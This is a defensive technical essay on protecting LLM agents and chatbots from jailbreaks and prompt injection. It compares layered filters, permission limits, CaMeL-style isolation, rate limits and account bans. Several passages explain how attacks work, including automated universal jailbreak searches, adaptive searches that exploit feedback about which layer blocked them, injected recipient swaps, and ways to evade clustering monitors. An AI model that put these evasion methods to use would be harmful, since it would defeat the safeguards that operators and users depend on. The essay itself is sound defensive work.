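The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested the safeguards on the leading AI companies' systems and found universal jailbreaks in every one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a known jailbreak for biological misuse to the earlier system, and over seven hours to invent a new jailbreak for the later system.

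That progress is narrow. In FAR.AI's *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker from UK AISI describes a single model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. Buying a more capable model doesn't solve this either. The institute found almost no correlation between capability and resistance to attack, and attributes the differences in resistance to how much effort the developer invested. In February 2026 it announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automates the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert time may soon no longer be a good measure of how hard a model is to break.

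The difficulty of finding a jailbreak can also be measured in dollars. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, built a toolkit that recombines known jailbreak techniques. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI found one for Grok 4.5 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each for under $300. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

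These prices are for an attacker with little skill. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours, though the testers had far more access than an ordinary user. The Decoder reports that finding one for GPT-5.5 took six hours, and that UK AISI couldn't verify OpenAI's final fix. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* says that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 after a US government directive, reportedly prompted by a jailbreak that Amazon found, and brought it back on 30 June with a new system for blocking jailbreaks. The leaderboard's figure is compatible with the experts' times because good safeguards now defeat cheap, automated recombination of old tricks, but delay specialists by hours or days.

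### The Opus 5 browser test

One result for prompt injection safeguards looks much better. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 environments containing attacks by professional testers, with 10 attempts in each. It ran the test once with no added safeguards and once in "auto mode", which combines probes on incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Model, with extended reasoning | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments broken | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Environments broken |
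|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The weaker models provide better evidence about auto mode because more attacks on them succeeded without it. About 400 of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, and one succeeded with them. Anthropic's earlier safeguards had a much smaller effect. In its November 2025 browser test, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with improved ones.

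Zero out of 129 is still compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of similar environments. The system card describes attackers who refined their attacks by interacting with the model, but showing that the safeguards hold would require attackers who refined them against auto mode itself. The limit of ten attempts is also low. The results table doesn't report how many harmless actions auto mode blocked, so readers can't weigh that drawback against the benefit.

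Anthropic's results were more modest when it used probes alone. In a test of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers broke Opus 5 in one scenario with or without probes, and Opus 4.8 in seven without them and eight with them. The check on outgoing actions may provide much of the protection in the browser, but the settings differ too much for a firm conclusion.

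### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose each of two filters stops 95% of attacks. If their errors are independent, 5% of 5% get through, or 0.25%. If the second filter misses half of the attacks the first one missed, 2.5% get through, ten times as many. Over 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 39% in the first case and 99% in the second.

The relevant rate is therefore how often the second filter misses attacks that got past the first. An analyst can measure it by running those attacks through the second filter. The vendor's 95% figure can't replace this measurement because it is an average over attacks that the first filter would mostly have stopped.

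One attack often gets past both filters because developers train them on similar collections of known attacks, so both are likely to miss a new style. Any filter that judges only the text will also pass a malicious note that reads like ordinary office business. If the filters are weaker than the model they guard, an attacker can get past all of them by communicating with the model in a language or code that none of them can interpret.

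Adaptive search makes the overlap worse. Even with independent errors, one attack in 400 gets past both filters, and the search finds and keeps that one. The search becomes much easier if the system reveals which layer blocked an attempt. Suppose two layers each independently let through one text in 1,000. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about a million attempts to beat both. An attacker who knows which layer blocked it can use about 1,000 attempts to find a passage that beats the first layer, keep it, and use about 1,000 more to find one that beats the second, provided the two passages work together.

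*DefenseComposer* (2026) tested stacks of defences on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fixed attacks succeeded 0.0% to 0.4% of the time. Attacks tailored to each stack succeeded 8% of the time against one pair of defences, 11% against another, and 8% against a stack of four. With 100 runs each, these three rates are statistically indistinguishable, so there is no sign that the two extra defences helped. They did harm in one case, where the agent could finish a transaction under each defence alone but the full stack garbled its choice of tool.

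Layered defences can still limit the damage when they don't prevent a breach. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, every defence that relied on the model eventually allowed a leak that scored at least 0.9 on a severity scale where 1 was full disclosure. When these defences were combined, they still leaked, but no leak in 5,000 attacks scored above 0.1.

The rule for combining filters matters as much as the number of filters. If either filter can block a message, two filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless messages may block nearly 2% together. If both must flag a message to block it, false alarms nearly vanish, but an attacker has to fool only one filter, so two independent filters that each catch 95% of attacks let through almost 10%. A two-stage classifier resembles the second arrangement, because messages the first stage clears never reach the second.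 Anthropic therefore set the first stage to escalate messages generously. The cascade saves money, but an analyst shouldn't count it as two barriers.

The most useful second layer checks something the attacker finds hard to disguise with the same text that gets past the first. He can word an email however he likes, but the stolen file still has to go to his address, which a check on outgoing actions can inspect. Similarly, a probe uses the model's activations, while a separate classifier uses the text.

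### Choosing for the two systems

| Defence | Email assistant | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Include them, and mark which text comes from strangers; assume no protection from a rehearsed attack | Include them for casual misuse |
| Training | Choose the model by its results under adaptive prompt injection | Choose it by expert jailbreak tests in the forbidden topics |
| Filters | Check outgoing actions first; add an input filter only if users can bear its false alarms | Use an exchange classifier, limited to the gravest topics |
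| Hidden test signals | Low priority, since the attacker can study the product | Unsuitable, since the user is the attacker and no separate task exists to protect |
| Probes | Use them on incoming text if the vendor offers them | Use them to screen all traffic and escalate |

False alarms matter a lot when choosing defenses for the email assistant. If a user gets 100 emails a day, a filter with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about one a day, and she would probably soon learn to dismiss the warnings. A check on outgoing actions interrupts her less, because the assistant sends far fewer messages than it reads. Before relying on any of these layers, the operator should test the complete assistant with attacks tuned to its exact combination of defenses. Because an attacker can rehearse 5,000 times, the operator should then still plan as if one email will eventually get through.

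Anthropic's test produced one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries. At that rate, the chatbot's attacker has roughly a 26% chance of finding one within his 60,000 attempts, though with only a single success to go on, the data would also fit anything from about 1% to 80%. The operator can lower the chance by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request, and by limiting the classifier to a few topics so that she can set it strictly. She should also test the deployed service from end to end, since Cunningham and colleagues found that ordinary bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks even when the classifiers were sound.

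## Limit what a successful attack can do

If a hostile email will eventually get past the filters, the operator has to decide beforehand how much it can do. The measures in this section are designed for a model that an attacker has already fooled and that will try to do whatever the attacker wants. They remove tools, data or ways to send data out, so more persuasive attack text doesn't help the attacker get past them.

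### Permissions and ways out

Applying least privilege to an agent starts with restricting its tools. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends giving an agent only the tools its task requires, running it under a restricted identity, and blocking outgoing connections by default. It also recommends listing what is permitted rather than what is forbidden.

The email assistant could have a tool that only replies within an existing thread, instead of one that can send anything to anyone. It should also have its own account instead of the user's login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. With a separate account, the mail server can withhold login codes and password-reset links from the assistant, which keeps an attack from spreading to the user's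 other services.

Operators can easily miss outbound channels. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, includes any tool that can request a web address, load an image or show the user a link to click. EchoLeak sent data out through a service on an approved domain, so operators also have to check what each approved service will fetch or forward.

Taking a dangerous tool away from an agent partway through a task protects private data only if it happens early enough. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* uses computer-checked proofs to show that the system has to remove the tool no later than the first untrusted read and never give it back. Suppose an assistant reads a stranger's email, looks up a private account number and only then loses its sending tool. An instruction planted in the email can make the assistant send the number before the tool is removed. Removing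 the tool between the email and the lookup would protect the number, but anything private already in the assistant's memory would still be exposed.

The proof covers agents that fix their plan in advance and injections that each trigger a single tool call. It does not establish that a system is useful. A system that denied every call would also pass, as the paper notes, so the analyst has to measure completed tasks separately.

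### Permissions that are dangerous together

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. A stranger needs all three to steal data, so removing any one of them is enough to prevent the theft. Willison says that vendors have almost always responded to such attacks by blocking the way to send data out, but nobody does this for users who connect tools from several suppliers themselves.

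Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because it also covers agents that can change things but not communicate externally. For example, an assistant that can read and delete mail but not send anything avoids Willison's combination, but a hostile email could still make it empty the mailbox.

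Meta applies the rule to an email bot in three ways. The bot may read mail only from trusted senders, it may work without private data, or it may send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

Each of these can still go wrong. A trusted sender's own assistant may have been hijacked and pass on the attacker's text. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. For example, an agent that reads web comments and can post from a company's public account could publish whatever a commenter wants. A bot that can't send anything can still give the user a false summary, perhaps with the attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's, and the user may then pay the attacker. Meta says its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answer.

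The rule also counts properties only within one session, so hostile text in saved notes can take effect in a later session that has different permissions. Meta allows an agent to browse the web first and open internal data afterwards, provided it can no longer communicate once it does. By the proof above, this is safe only if the agent held nothing private while it could still communicate.

### Six designs that restrict influence

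*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model translates a request into actions from a fixed list and never sees the results | Nothing, if it comes from fetched data |
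| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual model | A planner with tools never sees the data, and a model without tools reads it | Return a false value, such as a wrong address |
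| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, which software then runs | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

These designs address the same danger as Willison's and Meta's rules, but the rules limit which permissions an agent holds, while the designs restrict how a stranger's text can influence how the agent uses them. An assistant could therefore have all three of Meta's properties and still be fairly safe, if the text it reads can't determine what it does or where the data goes.

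### How CaMeL works

CaMeL is the best-known working system of this kind. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison goes through one of their examples in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address.

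1. **The plan.** A model called the privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, extract the name and the address, fetch the document, send it.
2. **Execution.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The privileged model doesn't see what they return.
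3. **Reading.** Where the program needs someone to understand a text, the interpreter gives it to a quarantined model, which has no tools. That model returns a value in a prescribed form, such as an email address.
4. **Tags.** The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their labels, so an address taken from untrusted notes is itself untrusted.
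5. **Rules.** Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call. For an unknown address, the system can ask the user.

The first three steps are the dual-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues found a vulnerability in it. An attacker who can write in the meeting notes can replace Bob's address with their own, and the program then runs as planned and sends the document to the attacker. The tags and rules are meant to prevent this. CaMeL calls its tags capabilities, but they are labels on data, whereas Hardy's capabilities are permissions to use a resource.

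### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL loses tasks because the privileged model must plan without seeing any data, and because the rules then forbid some of what it planned.

Stronger models lose less performance when they have to plan without seeing untrusted data. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran teams of CaMeL agents on 112 professional tasks with the data rules switched off. Task completion was 21.6 percentage points lower than for undefended agents on average across five models, but only 13.4 points lower for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

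CaMeL does much worse with small models. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested it on AgentDojo with 15 open models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. On average it completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% for an undefended agent, and used more than three times as many tokens. With one model, 68% of runs produced no working program. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed a similarly low share, 29 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

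*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measured how much the rules reduce task success by running AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without them. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL succeeded in 32 of 48 runs without the rules and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, successes fell from 34 to 18. The 48 runs cover only 16 different tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A better planner probably wouldn't recover most of the lost tasks, because some require what the rules forbid, such as paying a bill whose recipient is named in an untrusted file.

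The rules stopped few extra attacks in this test. Without the rules, attacks succeeded in 1 of 240 completed runs with GPT-5.2 and 4 of 382 with MiMo-v2.5, and no attacks succeeded with them. But in about two thirds of the test cases, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan would never contain, so planning first was usually enough to stop the attack. Attacks aimed at values the plan does use, like Bob's address, would test the rules better.

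### What CaMeL guarantees, and what it leaves open

When CaMeL works as designed, an attacker's text can't add a step to the program, no matter how many times the attacker tries. None of the filters in the previous section provides that guarantee. The attacker can still influence the program's values and which branches run.

Attacks on branches matter most for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for everything that might appear there. An average plan contained about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. One common branch closes cookie notices. An attacker can design an advertisement to look like a cookie notice, and the agent will click on it and land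 on the attacker's website while still following its plan. Data rules are hard to write for these agents because the same click could log in or delete a file.

Some requests let the data an agent reads control what it does. One of the banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs without rules, Garby and colleagues found that the planner had written a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, and the attacks succeeded. A rule about data flow cannot distinguish a genuine instruction in that file from a forged one, so it can only block both.

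CaMeL's interpreter has flaws too. Garby and colleagues found that inserting untrusted text into a longer string could make it count as trusted. The interpreter can also leak information when a program skips a step. Suppose a program sets a marker, clears it if the user's bank balance is low, and sends an email if the marker is still set. When the balance is high, the program skips the clearing step, so CaMeL doesn't label the marker secret and allows the email, which reveals that the balance is high. This flaw seems less urgent than the first because a stranger can't write such a program, but both show that the guarantee depends on the quality of the interpreter's code.

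The guarantee also fails when CaMeL agents send each other instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL with CaMeL's data rules turned off. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database before a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treats any request as trusted. The messaging agent then sent the applicants' details to the attacker as well as the colleague.

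The repair splits each request into an instruction, which may not contain anything a tool returned, and a set of values, which the receiving planner can't read. When AgentDojo's tasks were divided among several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with the repair. With the strongest models, the repair reduced the share of professional tasks completed by less than one further percentage point.

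### Successors in 2026

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before it runs. CaMeL applies its rules one call at a time, so it may not detect a missing approval until the last step of a long task. CaMeLoT converts the plan, which is a program, into a diagram of its possible paths and tests whether any path breaks a rule, such as "never disconnect a computer before the incident team approves". If one does, the planner receives that path and tries again. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

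Garby and colleagues built a replacement for CaMeL's interpreter and used a computer to prove that labelled data can't leak through it in the ways described above. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs while enforcing its rules, twice as many as CaMeL. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The planner is allowed to approve certain untrusted values before it could have read anything hostile. Most tasks don't need this permission, but some do. Without it, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Both successful attacks used the permission, in a task where the user asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified.

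CapLite is simpler. Before the model reads any data, it lists the actions that will change something, and ordinary code allows each one only if the user's request itself states the recipient, amount or other target. Xu and colleagues compared it with CaMeL and three other defences in which the agent's model writes part of its own protection.

| Defence | What code enforces | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
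|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | Permissions the model writes | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of tool calls the model writes | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned path and checklist the model writes | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | The developers' data rules, applied to the model's program | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | Fixed rules and the values in the user's request | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

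The attack was fixed, so the middle three rows probably understate what an adaptive attacker could do, but they still show the danger of letting a model write its own permissions. Within two model families, attacks got past Progent and IPIGuard more often when the model was larger, because larger models followed planted instructions more readily and did not write better protection. Mistakes in CaMeL's programs mostly made tasks fail instead of letting attacks through.

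CapLite's zero follows from its design, but the design protects only targets, so a hostile email can still influence the text of a message to someone the user named. The 28.1% is also a serious drawback. The most common failure was a plan that left out a necessary action, a mistake a stronger model might avoid.

### Asking the user

Meta's rule and CaMeL both fall back on the user's approval, so their protection depends a good deal on how carefully she checks what she approves. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a vigilant user to notice a wrong recipient or a manipulated paragraph. She may miss private data that the attacker has made the assistant encode in invisible characters. Drafts are harder to check by voice than on a screen, and someone who doesn't understand computer commands can't usefully approve them.

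Users should approve an exact message, not the use of a tool. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a case in which a user approves a reply, but the system records only that the assistant may send one email. A planted instruction makes the assistant send private data instead, which uses up the permission, so the system blocks the reply she wanted. If her approval covers only the exact reply, a planted instruction cannot make the assistant send anything else.

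Frequent approval requests wear down users' attention. Willison describes users who start saying yes to everything, and mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. These judgements come from experience, not from measurements of how fast attention fades, but simple arithmetic supports them. A user who approves 20 messages a day and meets one attack a year will approve about 7,300 harmless messages for each hostile one, and is unlikely to read the hostile one as carefully as the first.

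Designers should reserve a human approver's limited attention for actions that are hard to undo. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) proposes measuring the share of consequential actions that an agent can take without approval while staying secure. Strict data rules have an advantage on this measure because actions they can clear need no approval, a benefit that doesn't show up in counts of completed tasks. The paper's agent, which takes the rules into account when planning, needed less approval without completing fewer tasks.

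Another approach lets a model decide when to ask the user for approval. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a small model that sorts each proposed action into execute, ask or refuse. Anthropic's auto mode has a classifier check tool calls, and Willison reports that it is now the default in Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This approach saves the user's attention for doubtful cases, but an attacker may be able to fool the sorting model, so the analyst should count it as a filter.

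### The email assistant in three versions

The filled-in form describes the full-access version, in which a single model reads the whole mailbox and can send emails, delete them and save notes without approval.

In the guarded version, a single model still reads everything, but the user approves the exact text and recipient of every outgoing message. Beurer-Kellner et al. advise against exempting messages to colleagues, because an attacker may want the assistant to ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore an alert. The service strips invisible characters from drafts, blocks images and web requests, keeps deleted mail for 30 days, and saves no notes from sessions that have read strangers' mail.

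The strictly separated version works like CaMeL. A planner sees only the user's request, and quarantined models read the mail one message at a time. The assistant may send mail without asking only if the user named the recipient and the recipient is allowed to read everything in the message.

| | Full access | Guarded | Strictly separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a successful injection can still do | Steal any mail, including reset links; send messages in the user's name; delete mail; plant notes; spread to contacts | Falsify a summary; hide mail for a while; slip a harmful sentence into a draft that the user approves too quickly | Falsify what the assistant reports from that email; steer it between planned branches; put hostile text into a message to someone the user named |
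| "What is the status of Project A?" | Works | Works | Works |
| "Tell my regular collaborators I'm away next week" | Works | Works after approval | Asks the user to confirm the recipients, since they come from the mailbox |
| "Send this person the information he asks for" | Works | Works after approval | Stops and asks, since private mail would go to someone who may not read it |
| "Do whatever the accountant's email says" | Works | Works, with approval for messages | Lost |
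| Answering mail overnight | Works | Drafts only | Only messages that the user specified in advance |

The first three requests are Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' own examples, slightly shortened. They expected that planning first or separating the models would make an email assistant only slightly less useful in most cases. That may be right for the separation alone, but it looks too optimistic once rules about data flow apply, given the banking results.

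Full access is hard to justify for a mailbox that accepts mail from strangers, since a single well-tested email could expose everything in it. The guarded version suits a user at her desk who sends a few messages a day. Strict separation is better for unattended work because nobody is there to approve anything. An operator can also combine them, for instance by using the guarded version by day and only the separated one at night.

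None of the versions prevents a false summary, so a user who is about to pay an invoice or act on a legal deadline should open the original email. The assistant can make that easier by showing which message each statement came from.

### Why this does little against jailbreaks

Isolation doesn't prevent jailbreaks, because it protects the user from third parties, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. CaMeL's planner treats the user's request as trusted, so it would plan whatever he asked for. Removing permissions doesn't help either when the answer itself is harmful. Meta accordingly lists help to attackers among the threats that its rule doesn't cover.

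Narrow products are an exception. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a furniture shop's chatbot that accepts only requests resembling those on an approved list. If the shop also writes the answers in advance, a user who fools the model can only get one of those answers. A general chatbot can't work this way because its makers can't list every legitimate question.

Removing tools can reduce the harm when the attacker is a user who wants the system to act for him. A chatbot without network tools can't break into a computer itself, although it may explain how. For a biological weapon, the explanation may be all the attacker lacks, so it is more important to notice a user who keeps trying to get it.

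## Limit, notice and answer repeated attempts

An attacker who needs thousands of attempts to get one forbidden answer gives the operator many chances to slow the attack, notice it or close the attacker's account. These measures best suit public chatbots, because the attacker is one of the operator's customers.

### Rate limits, prices and feedback

A rate limit caps how many messages an account can send in a given time. The chatbot's form assumes 200 messages a day from each of ten accounts. The benefit of a lower limit depends on the shape of the risk curve. In the running example with unequal targets, cutting the attempts from 1,000 to 100 lowers the attacker's success rate only from 89% to 74%. If a system is so resistant that risk still grows in proportion to attempts, the same cut removes about nine tenths of the risk.

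Rate limits work best against automated searches. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, needed 660,000 queries to find a universal jailbreak for the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 800,000 for GPT-5's input classifier. At the form's limit of 2,000 messages a day, the shorter search would take 330 days.

The two searches cost $330 and $210, so price was no obstacle. At ten cents a query, the first would have cost $66,000, but an ordinary customer sending 50 messages a day would pay $150 a month. A charge or an identity check for each new account targets attackers better, because an attacker who keeps losing accounts faces it repeatedly and an ordinary customer only once.

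Operators should also hide the reason for a refusal. That costs little, though it only slows a patient attacker.

### The race between a success and a ban

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt leads the service to ban the account. An attempt can succeed, with chance p. It can fail and bring a ban, with chance (1 − p)d. Otherwise it fails without consequences, with chance (1 − p)(1 − d), and the attacker is back where he started. His chance S of succeeding before a ban therefore satisfies

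S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

When each attempt has only a small chance of working and a small chance of getting the attacker banned, the attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban depends only on the ratio of the two. Making attacks half as likely to work therefore helps about as much as making bans twice as likely.

Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5 put p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, at 0.56%. If 2% of failures lead to a ban, the chance S that an account succeeds before it is banned is about 22%, and an account makes 39 attempts on average before one or the other happens. An attacker with ten unconnected accounts then has a 1 − (1 − 0.22)^10, or about 92%, chance of succeeding on at least one.

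| Success per attempt | Ban after each failure | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56% | 2% | 22% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 0.56% | 10% | 5% | 42% | Almost 100% |
| 0.56% | 50% | 1% | 11% | 67% |
| 0.056% | 2% | 3% | 24% | 94% |

### What linking accounts is worth

If the provider recognises that the ten accounts belong to one attacker and closes them all at the first ban, his chance of success drops from 92% to 22%. Imperfect linking also helps a lot. If each ban has a 50% chance of exposing all his other accounts, his chance of success is 36%, and buying more accounts barely raises it. If only one ban in five exposes the rest, it is 58%.

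Bans also raise the cost of an attack. Davies and colleagues used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and say that ordinary accounts would probably have lost access. Suppose a service flags half of the 660,000 queries and closes an account after an average of 50 flags. The search would use up 6,600 accounts. At $20 each, they would cost $132,000, compared with $330 for the queries.

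The 22% and 92% rest on strong assumptions, including that all targets are equally hard. In the Opus 5 test, all the successes came from 13 of the 40 scenarios. If those 13 were equally vulnerable and the other 27 unbreakable, an attacker on a random scenario would have a 15% chance of success with one account and 32% with ten, so perfect linking would lower the attacker's chance by 17 percentage points instead of 70. The real reduction is probably in between, because a stronger attacker later broke all 40 scenarios.

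The formula also assumes that a ban takes effect before the next attempt. If someone reviews the flags once a day, the attacker can send all 200 of that day's messages before the ban, which gives him a 67% chance on a single account. Whether the service bans on the first flag or the third matters much less. If it flags 6% of failures and bans on the third flag, his chance is 24% instead of 22%.

Finally, p and d may both shift in the attacker's favour as he learns. He keeps what he learned on a banned account, so p can rise from one account to the next. d may fall because an attempt that nearly works probably looks less suspicious than a crude one.

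An operator can't raise d without limit, because she would ban innocent people too. If one harmless message in 100,000 led to a ban, an innocent user who sends 20 messages a day would have a 7% chance of losing the account within a year. Slowing a suspicious account down, or asking its owner for identification, does less harm than a ban when the suspicion is wrong.

### How many accounts attackers have

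Ten accounts is a low estimate for a well-funded attacker. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their aim was distillation, or training one model on another's answers. They bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

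Later campaigns were larger. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that in September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

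The accounts in the April to June count averaged about 26 exchanges a day, while those at the later peak averaged about 850. A limit of 200 messages a day would have hampered the later accounts but not the typical earlier one.

These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and it uses them to argue for export controls. Distillation is also easier to hide than jailbreaking, since each request can look ordinary. The figures are still good evidence of how many accounts a determined organisation can get. If an attacker had 3,500 unlinked accounts, the chance in every row of the table above would be near or somewhat below 100%, so the operator has to link accounts or make them expensive.

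Anthropic linked accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing, internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests. It has since tightened checks on education, research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters exploited most often. It also shares what it finds with other AI companies.

Checks on new accounts don't help when the attacker uses someone else's existing account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To catch this, the operator has to compare an account's current activity with its past activity.

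### Recognising one search across many accounts

Requests can also reveal that several accounts belong together. Researchers first developed this idea for image classifiers, which attackers fool by changing a picture slightly, checking the result and repeating until the classifier mislabels it. This sends the classifier many nearly identical pictures. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a detector that stores a numerical summary of each picture and flags a new picture if its summary is too close to its nearest neighbours in the record. The paper sets the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

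The system could clear its record after each detection. *Blacklight* (2020) criticised this because a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue the attack, and proposed a comparison that needs less computation and covers all users at once. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), defences like this reduced the success rate of the best attacks of the time to as low as 0%.

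Attackers then adapted, and a 2023 method called OARS probes the detector to learn how different two pictures must be to avoid detection, then keeps its queries that far apart. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) mentions another attack that got past Blacklight by changing a picture's frequency patterns. Defenders responded by looking at more than pairs of pictures. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) examines the whole query history, and the 2026 paper also checks whether the classifier's answers change in a suspiciously regular way over time.

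Text is harder to compare because attackers can reword it freely. Many harmless users also ask chatbots similar questions, so the defender also has to judge whether a group of similar requests is harmful.

Sabolić and colleagues tested a defence of this kind, in which a second model reads each group once it has five members. Blocking the whole group stopped ordinary searches because every further query got the same answer, which left the attacker nothing to learn from. They then adapted the attacks in three ways:

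- **Spreading out.** The attacker made his queries different enough that no group grew large enough for review. This got 97% to 100% of harmful requests through. It still worked at least 89% of the time when he had to guess which model the defender used to measure similarity.
- **Fooling the reviewer.** The attacker let the queries form a group but added text that made the second model judge it harmless. This worked for every request.
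- **Provoking false blocks.** The attacker steered harmful queries into groups of ordinary questions, so that the defence blocked innocent users. With 250 queries, 0.1% of all traffic, he raised the share of harmless queries blocked by 5.2 percentage points.

The third attack could make a defence so unpopular that the operator switches it off. But the test defence had no access to account data, and its attackers could send thousands of queries per request. Rate limits and bans would make sending that many queries much harder, so grouping probably works better alongside them than these results suggest.

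The monitor that Brown and colleagues built held up better against human attackers. Over two months, six testers used 1,159 user identities to attack successive versions of the monitor, with full view of its scores and groups. They tended to reuse variants of the same attack even after switching identity, which helped the monitor catch them. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens.

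The monitor is better used to choose cases for closer review than to ban users automatically, because its error rate is too high for automatic bans. With 100 harmless conversations for each hostile one, it caught 66% of split-up attacks and wrongly interrupted 1.5% of harmless conversations. If only one conversation in 10,000 were hostile, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 150 false alarms for each hostile conversation.

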